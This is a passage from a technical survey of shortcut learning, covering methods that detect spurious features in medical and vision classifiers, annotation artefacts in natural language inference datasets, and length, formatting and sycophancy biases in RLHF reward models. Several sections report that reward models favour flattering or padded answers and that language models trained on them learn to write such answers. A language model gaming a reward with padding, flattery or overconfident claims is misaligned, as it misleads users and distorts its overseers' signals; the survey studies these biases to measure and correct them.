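A single ranking for a whole dataset can hide a shortcut that appears in different places in different images. The August 2026 extension of OSCAR therefore calculates two maps for each image. One shows where the examined model agrees with the attribute model, and the other shows where it agrees with the reference model. The extension then groups images with similar pairs of maps. The main experiments used eight groups, and an image could belong partly to several.

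The groups help find the model's mistakes. Achara and colleagues estimated each group's error rate on half of the test images, then used these rates to pick the riskiest fifth of the other half. In all five datasets, that fifth contained far more than a fifth of the errors. A person checking the model could start with those images.

In two of the datasets, the shortcut was directly related to the recording process. In Camelyon17, which contains images of lymph-node tissue from breast cancer patients, it was the group of medical centres that supplied the tissue. In ISIC2019, a collection of skin images, it was the original data source. Separate networks identified the group of centres with 91% accuracy and the source with 99%.

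These shortcuts were hard to locate. When the researchers covered the eighth of each tissue image with the strongest shortcut scores, the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups widened by 4 to 10 percentage points, although covering shortcuts should narrow it. On the chest X-rays, the same test narrowed the gap in three of four comparisons, by up to 12 points. Achara and colleagues attribute the wider gap on tissue images to staining, colour and scanner characteristics, which affect the whole image and so remain when part of it is covered. Reducing the shortcut regions' influence inside the network while strengthening that of the task regions did narrow the gap on the tissue images, but only by about 2 to 4 points, from initial gaps of 32 and 40 points.

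A region on the maps gets a positive score if both models rank it unusually high or both rank it unusually low, so a bright square can mark a part of the image that neither model uses much. The extension still examines one known attribute at a time, so a hospital would have to repeat the analysis for every scanner, department or patient characteristic it suspected.

### Describing and removing image patches

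Kuhn and colleagues' method requires no list of suspects. It works on vision transformers, networks that cut an image into small square patches and process these as a sequence. The method has seven steps:

1. Train the transformer for its task and run it on a separate set of validation images.
2. Average the network's final-layer representation of all the patches in each image, and sort the images into two clusters.
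3. Pick the 20 images closest to the centre of each cluster.
4. Within these images, find the 200 patches per cluster that differ most from the patches in the other cluster. These are the *prototype patches*.
5. Have a multimodal language model, which accepts both images and text, describe the prototype patches. A second language model then summarises the descriptions and names a possible shortcut.
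6. Choose the cluster that contains the shortcut. An expert can do this, or a formula can pick the cluster whose images mostly share one label and in which the network is confidently right about that label but confidently wrong about the other.
7. In each new image, delete the patches that resemble the prototypes of the shortcut cluster, then let the network classify what is left. Retraining its last layer on such reduced images improves the result.

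Kuhn and colleagues used the automatic formula to test the method on three datasets. In the skin-lesion images, half the benign lesions in the training data had coloured bandages next to them, but only 10 of the 2,000 malignant ones did. The knee X-rays had a planted shortcut, one that researchers add on purpose so that they know what a detector should find. The team had inserted left or right markers into 50% of the healthy knees and 2.5% of the arthritic ones. In ImageNet-W, a set of everyday photographs, Chinese watermarks often appeared on pictures of cartons. The table gives the *worst-group accuracy*, which here is the accuracy on images where the shortcut suggests the wrong answer, such as malignant lesions with a bandage:

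| Dataset | Clustering accuracy | Worst group, original model | Patches deleted | Patches deleted and last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 76.0% | 51.7% | 61.0% | 74.7% |
| Knee X-rays | 100% | 37.3% | 80.0% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet-W | 91.6% | 69.0% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

Average accuracy also rose on all three datasets. The method deleted patches in 86–100% of the images that contained the shortcut and in at most 8.5% of those that didn't. The worst-group figures come from three training runs per dataset and vary by six or seven points between runs. In the skin and knee data, the team had also pasted the bandages and markers into the worst-group test images, so results may be worse on images where these occur naturally.

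About a quarter of the skin lesion images contained a bandage. If the 76.0% for this dataset measures how often an image's cluster matched whether it showed a bandage, a method that put every image in the "no bandage" cluster would have scored almost as high, at about 75%. The later steps seem to have made up for the poor clustering, because all 200 prototype patches that Kuhn and colleagues checked from the shortcut cluster showed a bandage.

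Heatmaps show only where a region is, while the written descriptions also state what is in it. Kuhn and colleagues showed 50 people descriptions from three language models and asked which one probably described a shortcut. The participants were right 91.2% of the time, compared with 51.3% expected from guessing. However, all the descriptions came from the cluster that the formula had already picked, and the team had checked that the right answer was among them. The study therefore shows that people can recognise a described shortcut, but not that they would notice when there is none. The formula cannot indicate that a shortcut is absent either, because it always picks one of the two clusters, even in a clean dataset.

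Descriptions also work only for things people can name. For the knee X-rays, one language model summarised the cluster without markers as "Prominent shadows or contrasts between light and dark areas". A reader couldn't tell from this whether the image model relied on bone structure or scanner settings. If the shortcut were a difference in contrast across the whole image, deleting a few patches would not remove it.

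In photographs of celebrities' faces, the prototype patches showed the colour of clothes, jewellery and neckties rather than the expected shortcut, gender. Many of these features correlated with the label, and when the team removed one, the network switched to another. A developer would therefore have to rerun the detector after each correction and test the corrected model on groups that the first search had not considered.

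## Words that give away the label in sentence-pair datasets

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open. These three labels are called entailment, contradiction and neutral. For example, "A man is sitting in a dim restaurant" leaves open whether "He is eating food". The label describes a relation between the two sentences, so the hypothesis alone should reveal little about it. In the two largest early datasets, however, people wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label, and their habits left clues to the label in what they wrote.

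### How the clues get in

SNLI, a dataset from 2015, has about 570,000 sentence pairs. Crowd workers, people paid online for small tasks, read the caption of a photograph, which served as sentence A. They then wrote one sentence that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. MultiNLI used the same method with other kinds of text, such as fiction, letters and telephone conversations.

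One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The true sentence was "There are at least three people on a loading dock", the possible one was "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", and the false one was "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues found the same patterns throughout the dataset (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, 2018). Workers made a detail vaguer to write a true sentence, added a purpose or an adjective to write a possible one, and often added a negation to write a false one. "Sleeping" also indicates a false sentence, because it rules out almost any activity in a photograph, and so does "cat", probably because many of the captions describe dogs.

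The instructions may have encouraged some of this. In their example, "Two dogs are running through a field" became "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are both among the five words most closely linked to implied sentences. Length is also a clue, since 60% of implied sentences have seven words or fewer, while the median for neutral ones is nine. Gururangan and colleagues call such traces *annotation artefacts*, which are recording artefacts left by the people who write or label the examples.

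### Models that see only sentence B

Two groups measured the effect in 2018 by training models on B alone, a partial-input baseline. One was Gururangan's. The other was Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. These are the accuracies:

| Method | SNLI | MultiNLI, same genres as in training | MultiNLI, other genres |
|---|---|---|---|
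| Always the most common label | 34.3% | 35.4% | 35.2% |
| B only, Gururangan and colleagues | 67.0% | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| B only, Poliak and colleagues | 69.0% | 55.5% | 55.2% |

Poliak and colleagues examined ten datasets, and their model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, including some in which nobody had written B to fit a given label. In one, software made B by replacing a word in A with a supposed paraphrase, and bad replacements often produced ungrammatical sentences. Of 50 sentences that the model correctly labelled "not implied", 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of 50 that it correctly labelled "implied".

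In another dataset, the model correctly judged "Experts were sentient" to be true and "The campaign was sentient" to be false. These judgements reflect knowledge about the world, so success with B alone doesn't show that the clue is an artefact.

Gururangan and colleagues also split the test sets into "easy" pairs, which their B-only model had classified correctly, and "hard" pairs, which it had misclassified. The best of three leading full-input models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on annotation artefacts. That may be true, but the hard pairs could also be harder for other reasons. The full-input model also seems to have learned a good deal from sentence A, since it correctly classified most of the hard pairs, all of which the B-only model got wrong.

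### What a partial-input baseline proves

If a model given only sentence B succeeds on a dataset, a model given both sentences could reach the same score without using A, so that score is not evidence of inference. Like any partial-input baseline, the B-only result doesn't show whether a model given both sentences does ignore A.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this directly. On SNLI, their B-only model reached 70% and their full-input model 91%. They took 300 pairs that either the B-only model or a simple word-counting model had classified correctly, then rewrote A to change the right answer and left B as it was. In one B, for example, a little girl was riding her ox in a desert. In the original A, she was walking an ox in a green field, which contradicts B. In the new A, the ox was carrying her through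 the Sahara.

A B-only model gives the same answer before and after such an edit, so it must fail on every pair it originally got right. The full-input model was correct on 73% of the edited pairs on average. It did worst, at 42%, when the edit changed the answer from "neutral" to "implied", although the paper describes accuracy as consistently above 70%. The model clearly used A, but it may still have based many of its answers on clues in B.

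A failed baseline doesn't prove that a dataset is clean either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, a 2019 paper, planted code words in both sentences so that only the combination identified the label. A full-input model can easily exploit that combination, but a B-only model can't detect it. Similarly, neither the laptop nor the week alone identified the application in the network example.

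Comparing the two scores can also mislead when the test pairs are too difficult for the full-input model. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote sentences intended to fool existing models. On the last two of the dataset's three rounds, a full-input model trained on the dataset scored about 43%, hardly better than a B-only model at about 42%. The full-input model had still learned to use A, because it scored 86% on MultiNLI, where the B-only model scored between 52% and 55%.

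### Testing one word at a time

A B-only model shows that clues exist but doesn't identify the words that carry them. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a simple test for each word:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n).

Here *n* is the number of times the word appears, p̂ is the share of those appearances that have a particular label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information about the label. With three equally common labels, p₀ is one third. The denominator is how much p̂ typically varies by chance.

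Suppose a word appears in 400 examples, of which 220 are contradictions. Its observed share is 0.55, which is 0.217 above one third. Dividing that difference by the standard error, 0.0236, gives a z of about 9.2. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so some will have a fairly high z by chance. To account for this, Gardner and colleagues divided their significance level of 1% by 28,000, which raises the threshold to a z of about 5.

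Gururangan and colleagues had ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which, in a dataset with equally common labels, depends only on the share p̂ unless the analyst adjusts for rare words. The z-statistic takes the number of appearances into account, as three hypothetical words show:

| Appearances | Share labelled "contradiction" | z | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 3.2 | no |
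| 400 | 55% | 9.2 | yes |
| 40,000 | 36% | 11.3 | yes |

The third word has the highest z but barely helps to predict the label. Like adjusted mutual information, the z-statistic accounts for chance agreement, but it measures how certain a correlation is, not how strong. It also treats each appearance of a word as independent, as BiasSeeker does with packets, so 100 sentences from one worker with a favourite phrase would exaggerate the evidence for a general habit among workers.

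More words cross the threshold in a larger dataset. In Gardner and colleagues' model of biased writing, people discard some of the examples that don't fit their expectations. If positive and negative film reviews are equally common, and writers discard a tenth of the negative ones that contain "amazing", the positive share of the remaining "amazing" reviews is 1 / (2 − 0.1), or 52.6%. The z-score is 1.7 for 1,000 such reviews and 5.3 for 10,000. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change the bias, but makes it easier for a statistician, and possibly a model, to detect.

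To test whether models respond to such words, the team gave trained models a single word as the whole input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. A model trained on SNLI gave the label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-z words. The team warns that a model may treat a word differently in a full sentence.

The test is now used to audit new datasets. *CKBP v2* (2023), which presents a collection of statements about everyday knowledge, applied it to 3,852 words and flagged 83, but judged them harmless because they were infrequent.

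### Whether every give-away word is an artefact

Gardner and colleagues also argue that in a dataset meant to test whether a machine understands language, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so the word alone should not determine the answer. They accept that relying on the word is sensible if the aim is only to sort reviews.

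Eisenstein (2022) objects in *Informativeness and Invariance* that this treats very different words alike. In reviews by people who like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" would correlate with a positive label. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The correlation for "pizza" would disappear among reviewers who dislike pizza, but it's hard to imagine reviewers who would use "amazing" as a criticism.

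Eisenstein also shows that a word can matter without correlating with the label. If half of all positive and half of all negative reviews use a negation ("wasn't disappointing", "wasn't delicious"), neither the negation nor the adjective by itself predicts the label, though changing either one reverses the meaning. Natural text almost never has this balance, so nearly every word correlates with the label to some degree. He concludes that only knowledge of the task can separate the harmful correlations from the rest.

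This objection is convincing for anyone looking for shortcuts. A high z is a reason to examine a word, but whether the word is a shortcut depends on whether changing it would change the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features the label really depends on are the more common kind in language tasks. Negation is hard to classify because it gives away the label in SNLI and also changes what a sentence means.

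Removing every correlation would be harmful as well as difficult. According to *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022), balancing a dataset too little leaves spurious correlations in it, and balancing it too much discards meaningful signal. Crude filtering can also create a new artefact. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a team deletes all contradictions containing "no", the word then indicates that a pair is not a contradiction.

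### From candidate patterns to a test of the model

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, combine the search for correlations with a test of whether a trained model depends on them. Their method has six steps, with the figures here for MultiNLI:

1. GPT-4o, a language model, reads 5,000 sentence pairs in small batches without their labels. It proposes surface patterns, such as a negation word in B, and writes a line of code for each that checks whether a pair contains the pattern.
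2. Qwen3-32B, a language model from another developer, checks the code against the description, and GPT-4o corrects mistakes. Discarding duplicates and faulty code reduces 625 candidates to 172.
3. A statistical test finds the patterns associated with a label in 70% of the data and repeats the test on the other 30%. The ten best survivors go forward.
4. The researchers run the trained model on pairs where a pattern suggests the wrong label. The pattern stays in only if the model gives that label more often than it does when the pattern is absent.
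5. GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code checks that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without knowing the intended answer.
6. The researchers compare the model's probability for the suggested label before and after the rewrite. They count the pattern as one the model exploits if the probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

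The first three steps examine the dataset and the last three examine the model. Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models from the late 2010s whose weaknesses on this task were already known. They confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in all three training runs. Here are four of the ten:

| Pattern | Suggested label | Odds ratio | Fall in BERT's probability | Confirmed on |
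|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B share more than two words | implied | 3.5 | 15.0 points | both |
| Negation word in B | contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 points | both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in A, "no" or "none" in B | contradiction | 5.4 | 6.8 points | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in A, "never", "none" or "no" in B | contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 points | neither |

The odds ratio is the odds of the label with the pattern divided by the odds without it. In general, a strong correlation in the data need not affect the model. The paper cites the failure of the last pattern, which has the highest ratio, as proof of this, but it is a poor example. The estimated fall was about as large as for negation words, and with only 27 usable pairs, the team had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size.

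The rewrites are the weakest part of the method. A reviewer checked 50 of the accepted rewrites for this task and judged that five did not fully preserve the label, for instance because "never" had become "rarely". If the model responds to such changes, its probability for the original label should fall, and five cases in 50 could lower the average by up to 10 points. These changes can't fully explain the fall, because RoBERTa's probability hardly changed on the rewrites for the third pattern in the table. A rewrite also removes several patterns at once if they occur together, so the measured fall is an upper limit on the effect of each pattern.

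### Using the patterns to correct a model

Each pattern is a line of code, so it can also sort the training data into groups without manual labelling. Ravuru and Srivastava used these groups to retrain the models, then tested them on HANS, a set of pairs in which B reuses words from A but often doesn't follow from it. BERT's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's rose from 74.5% to 78.6%. The original BERT had labelled almost every pair "implied". The retrained BERT still got only 19% to 55% of the non-implied pairs right, depending on how B reused the words.

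A simpler method, a list of ten words ranked by pointwise mutual information, achieved much of this. With the same correction method, BERT reached 60.5% using the word list and 63.8% using patterns from UNMASK, although the team tried the word list in only one training run.

CivilComments is a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless. Comments that mention groups such as Muslims or Black people are more often labelled toxic. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy across 16 groups, defined by which of eight identities a comment mentions and whether it is toxic. Retraining the last layer of each network on balanced groups from UNMASK raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. An earlier study reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. UNMASK matched hand labelling on this dataset, though the 70.1% is the earlier study's published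 figure and was not reproduced under the same conditions.

The ten patterns for CivilComments included terms for six of the eight identities. They also included insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing the insults had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability that a comment was toxic by 67 points. Insults are often what makes a comment toxic, so they are at least partly real evidence and not just a shortcut.

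The result was different for film reviews. Words such as "superb" and "terrible" had odds ratios of about 5, yet none of the 13 patterns that the team could test affected BERT's predictions. This is probably because the reviews still contained enough criticism or praise in other words for BERT to recognise it. Ravuru and Srivastava's explanation is that words like "superb" express the very thing the task measures, but the same is true of insults. The test shows whether a prediction depends on particular wording when the correct label stays the same, which is close to Eisenstein's criterion, but not whether the wording is legitimate evidence.

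### Patterns in reward data

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the first three steps to RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, which score a language model's responses. It contains chosen and rejected responses to the same prompts, in six subsets. The team didn't test any reward model, so the results concern only the benchmark:

| Subset | Pattern | Response more often | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
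| Safety | Prompt about personal information, response with a refusal phrase | chosen | 161 |
| Safety | Apologetic words | chosen | 25.5 |
| Maths | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | chosen | 22.7 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | rejected | 6.4 |
| Factuality | Section headings | chosen | 2.8 |

Many of the patterns come from length and formatting, which are a wider problem in human preference data. It is less clear whether the others are artefacts. Refusing to disclose someone's personal information may be the right response, so the largest odds ratio could reflect what the benchmark is meant to reward. The paper concludes that the maths subset rewards its opening phrase over correctness, but it didn't compare equally correct responses, and the phrase may come from a model that was often right. The finding on headings is also modest, since only 47% of the responses with headings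 were chosen.

In the subset that tests whether responses follow precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed. Either the subset has no surface clues, or it has only clues that a line of code can't express, such as topic or tone. Ravuru and Srivastava note that their method can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

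## Length and style in human preference data

Preference data record which of two answers to the same question a person preferred. Developers use them to teach language models qualities that are hard to define, such as helpfulness. Ravuru and Srivastava's method picked out length and formatting in one such dataset without being given a list of features to check. Researchers have worried about both for years, because a model can learn to reward long answers and lists instead of good answers. It is harder to tell when a model is wrong to reward length and formatting than when it is wrong to rely on a scanner's mark, because people may want longer or formatted answers.

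### How preferences train a language model

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first train a *reward model*, which reads a question and an answer and gives the answer a score *R*. The Bradley–Terry model links these scores to people's choices. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A ≻ B) = exp(*R*<sub>A</sub>) / (exp(*R*<sub>A</sub>) + exp(*R*<sub>B</sub>)) = 1 / (1 + exp(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)).

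Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. In the second stage, the language model answers many questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty stops the language model from moving too far from its starting point.

Suppose answer A is accurate and 100 words long, while answer B is a little less accurate and 300 words long. One reward model scores only the content. Another adds 0.5 for every 100 words:

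| Answer | Content | Length bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (100 words) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| B (300 words) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Based on content alone, a person prefers A with a probability of 62%. The length bonus lowers that probability to 38%, which reverses the ranking.

The second stage then magnifies this error. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the language model that best balances reward against the penalty:

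π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) exp(*R*(*x*, *y*) / β).

Here π₀ is the probability that the original model gives answer *y* to question *x*, and β is the strength of the penalty. If the original model wrote A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the new model writes B exp(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ 148 times as often as A. Real training stops short of this ideal, but a modest bias in the scores can still produce a strong bias in the model's answers.

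A reward model is also applied to unfamiliar data sooner than most models are. As soon as the second stage begins, the language model starts to write answers that the reward model scores highly, including answers much longer than those in the dataset.

### How much of the reward was length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of RLHF's apparent success came from response length. They trained small Llama models on three datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a language model was prompted to write better and worse replies, so no person judged them.

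| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average length before and after RLHF, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the original model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the original model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

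To separate length from other improvements, the team sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word) and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. The 2% figure for WebGPT is shaky because the answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length. With a stronger penalty, which kept the two sets of answers closer together, the figure was 15%.

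For the last row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to answers of a fixed target length. This worked about as well as the learned reward. The judges were language models used in place of people, and they may favour longer answers, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the original model produced longer text than the length-only reward did, yet won only 48% of comparisons. Training for length must therefore have changed something else about the answers.

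The obvious remedy is to discard pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often. This worked well on Stack, where the language model's answers shrank to 148 tokens on average and the judges preferred them to the standard RLHF answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length fell only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing, so the model had apparently learned little apart from length.

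Reward models have improved since then, but the problem remains. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art. They still found biases related to length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They also found new biases towards the styles of particular language models, and others related to the order of answers.

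### Answers that differ in one feature

A correlation between length and reward doesn't show what a reward model responds to, because long answers differ from short ones in many ways. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore made *counterfactual pairs*, which differ as far as possible in one feature only. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and followed four steps:

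1. GPT-4o answers the question.
2. A language model rewrites the answer to add the feature, for example by turning prose into a list.
3. It rewrites the result to remove the feature again.
4. Reward models and people compare the versions from steps 2 and 3.

Step 3 is useful even though the original answer already lacks the feature, because a rewrite also changes other things, such as word choice. Comparing two rewrites should cancel out most of these changes.

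Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference. The four reward models disagreed with that choice on 39.4% of pairs on average, where choosing at random would give 50%. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. The models strongly favoured lists, but so did people, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of those pairs. Three commercial language models that developers use as judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

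The edits can change more than the feature they target. In the paper's example for length, the short answer is that exercise improves heart health and reduces stress. The long version also recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol. A reader who prefers the long version may want the added information rather than a longer answer.

The training data contain weaker versions of the same preferences. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used a list, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time, and the figure for jargon was 54.4%. On the counterfactual pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. These results suggest that training can turn a slight imbalance into a strong preference, at least for jargon.

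Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models with extra examples. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the other answer as the preferred one. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general benchmark hardly changed. Nearly all the improvement came from vagueness (down 22.8 percentage points) and jargon (down 17.1). Disagreement over length fell by 3.4 points, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

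The team attributes these increases to overcorrection, since the original reward models favoured lists about as much as people did and sycophancy somewhat less. The method makes this likely because the feature is in the losing answer of every new example, which replaces the original correlation with its opposite. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) instead uses tied pairs, in which neither answer counts as better, and selects those that most affect the model's reliance on spurious features.

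### Finding features without a list

Counterfactual pairs can only test features that somebody has thought of. A 2026 correction method, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, covers five, including exclamation marks and bold text, and acknowledges that it may not generalise to others. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, a paper first released in October 2025, start from the data instead. Their method has three steps:

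1. An existing model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. The method subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network, then learns to reconstruct this difference from a set of 32 features, of which only about four may be active for any one pair.
2. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes how the answers differ, for example "uses emojis". Another language model applies the description to 300 other pairs. The feature stays only if these judgements correlate significantly with its actual values.
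3. A logistic regression estimates how each remaining feature affects people's choices.

The limit on active features makes them readable, because features that stand for common, distinct differences then give the best reconstruction. Without the limit, the network could spread each difference over all 32 features, and none would need to correspond to anything a person could name. An average of 19.6 of the 32 features per dataset passed the check in step 2, compared with 4.9 when the team used principal components, a standard way to summarise data without such a limit.

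The regression in step 3 is

P(A ≻ B) = σ(α + β*z* + γℓ),

where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*t*)), *z* is the value of the feature, and ℓ is the difference in word count. The coefficient β measures the link between the feature and people's choices for a given difference in length.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. These are some of the features they found, with the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points:

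| Dataset | Feature | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes on a public website) | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Gives no personal opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
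| Reddit (upvotes) | Informal language or slang | +7 |

Some preferences reverse between datasets. Flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Developers commonly merge these datasets, which gives the reward model contradictory training signals.

The features capture much of what is predictable about people's choices, with an average AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a full reward model. In Community Alignment, some people also explained their choices in writing. These explanations matched at least one active feature in 60.4% of cases, and at least one of four random inactive features in 33.3%.

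### Traces of how the answers were made

A dataset can reveal a preference only if the answers being compared differ in the relevant respect, which depends on how the data were collected. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models, which differed in tone and in their willingness to answer at all. For Community Alignment, according to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), a single model wrote every answer. It was told to produce four candidates with diverse values, so they differ mainly in content.

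This may explain the surprising result for sustainability. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A model told to vary its values had probably brought it up anyway. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely reason, because three quarters of the people who labelled Community Alignment described themselves as politically left or centre. A reward model trained on these preferences could learn to penalise sustainability in general, even in answers to questions about the environment.

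Many of the refusals that lost on LMArena correctly turned down toxic requests, and the answers that beat them often contained unsafe material. Reversing the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, then retraining a reward model, raised its accuracy on RewardBench2's safety questions from 8.9% to 46.2% (chance is 25%) and left its other scores about the same. This is good evidence that the feature affects what a reward model learns and doesn't merely correlate with the votes. However, reversing the labels overrules the voters on grounds of safety rather than recovering what they wanted.

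The paper acknowledges that the evidence for most other features is correlational. The regression controls for length but not for answer quality. If stronger language models also use more headings and bold text, part of the 19-point advantage is due to their better content. The paper also notes that embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct. It would therefore be difficult to use this method to show that people choose a well-formatted wrong answer over a plain correct one, which is the case that would most worry a developer.

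### Audits in 2026

Several 2026 methods search for unknown biases in the trained reward model instead of the data. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026), a language model repeatedly proposes and refines candidate biases. One leading reward model favoured answers with redundant spaces between words, which few people would have thought to test. It also often favoured answers with made-up content. The paper counts a feature as a bias if the reward model favours it and a language model judge does not. This definition misses any bias the two models share, and Bharadwaj and colleagues' results suggest that vagueness would be one. *RewardExplainer* (2026) avoids a fixed list of biases by comparing high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones. It then tests each proposed explanation by editing answers and rescoring them with the reward model.

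*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) tries to separate spurious criteria from real signs of quality. One test measures how well a criterion predicts the preference labels, first across all items and then only among items with the same value of a suspected feature. For a criterion that depended on a planted token, the AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.50, so all of its predictive power came from the token. For two criteria that measured real quality, the AUROC stayed at about 0.6.

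The audit was less successful with shortcuts that nobody had planted. The statistical tests wrongly flagged none of 112 quality criteria, but they also flagged only 6 of 68 criteria that the researchers considered irrelevant. The audit caught the rest through a separate review of what each criterion measures. Deciding whether a criterion should matter therefore depended mostly on its meaning, which the statistical tests could not assess.

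### Shortcut or genuine preference

Preference data may not show whether people prefer longer answers or more informative ones. Suppose each additional 100 words in a dataset's answers adds one useful fact. A reward of 0.5 per 100 words and a reward of 0.5 per fact predict the same choices, no matter how many pairs the dataset contains. The rewards differ only for answers that break this pattern. For example, a 300-word answer with one fact gets 1.5 from the length reward and 0.5 from the fact reward. The dataset contains no such answers, but a language model trained on the length reward will learn to write them.

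Researchers can test whether people prefer length itself by padding an answer without adding facts and asking people to choose between the two versions. If people reject the padded version, length was a shortcut. If they choose it, they may like length for its own sake, or they may have judged in a hurry and taken length as a sign of effort. The label records only the choice, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

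The case for controlling for style is strongest where reward models' scores conflict with people's judgements of counterfactual pairs. Reducing the reward a model gives to jargon or vagueness brings its scores closer to people's own choices, without anyone having to decide what people should like. Even a genuine preference may need a limit. People who prefer 230 tokens to 100 don't necessarily want 1,000, but a reward that keeps growing with length would favour the longest response. Controlling for style also makes sense when comparing language models, because a developer could otherwise raise a model's ranking by adding headings to its responses.

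One argument against correction is that people agreed with the reward models about lists, and the correction made agreement worse. Singhal and colleagues also concede that length can be a legitimate goal, because longer answers may be more informative. When detail makes an answer longer, holding length constant removes part of the value of that detail. A uniform correction also ignores differences between people. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the people who labelled Community Alignment prefer paragraphs to lists, although the group as a whole strongly prefers lists. Adjusting for each person's preference on this one feature slightly improved predictions.

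Correcting one feature can also push a language model towards another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a leading reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the length penalty, the same training changed neither confidence nor accuracy. One likely reason is that dropping caveats shortens an answer, and reward models tend to score caveats poorly anyway. The experiment shows that the penalty caused both changes, but not that greater confidence caused the errors.

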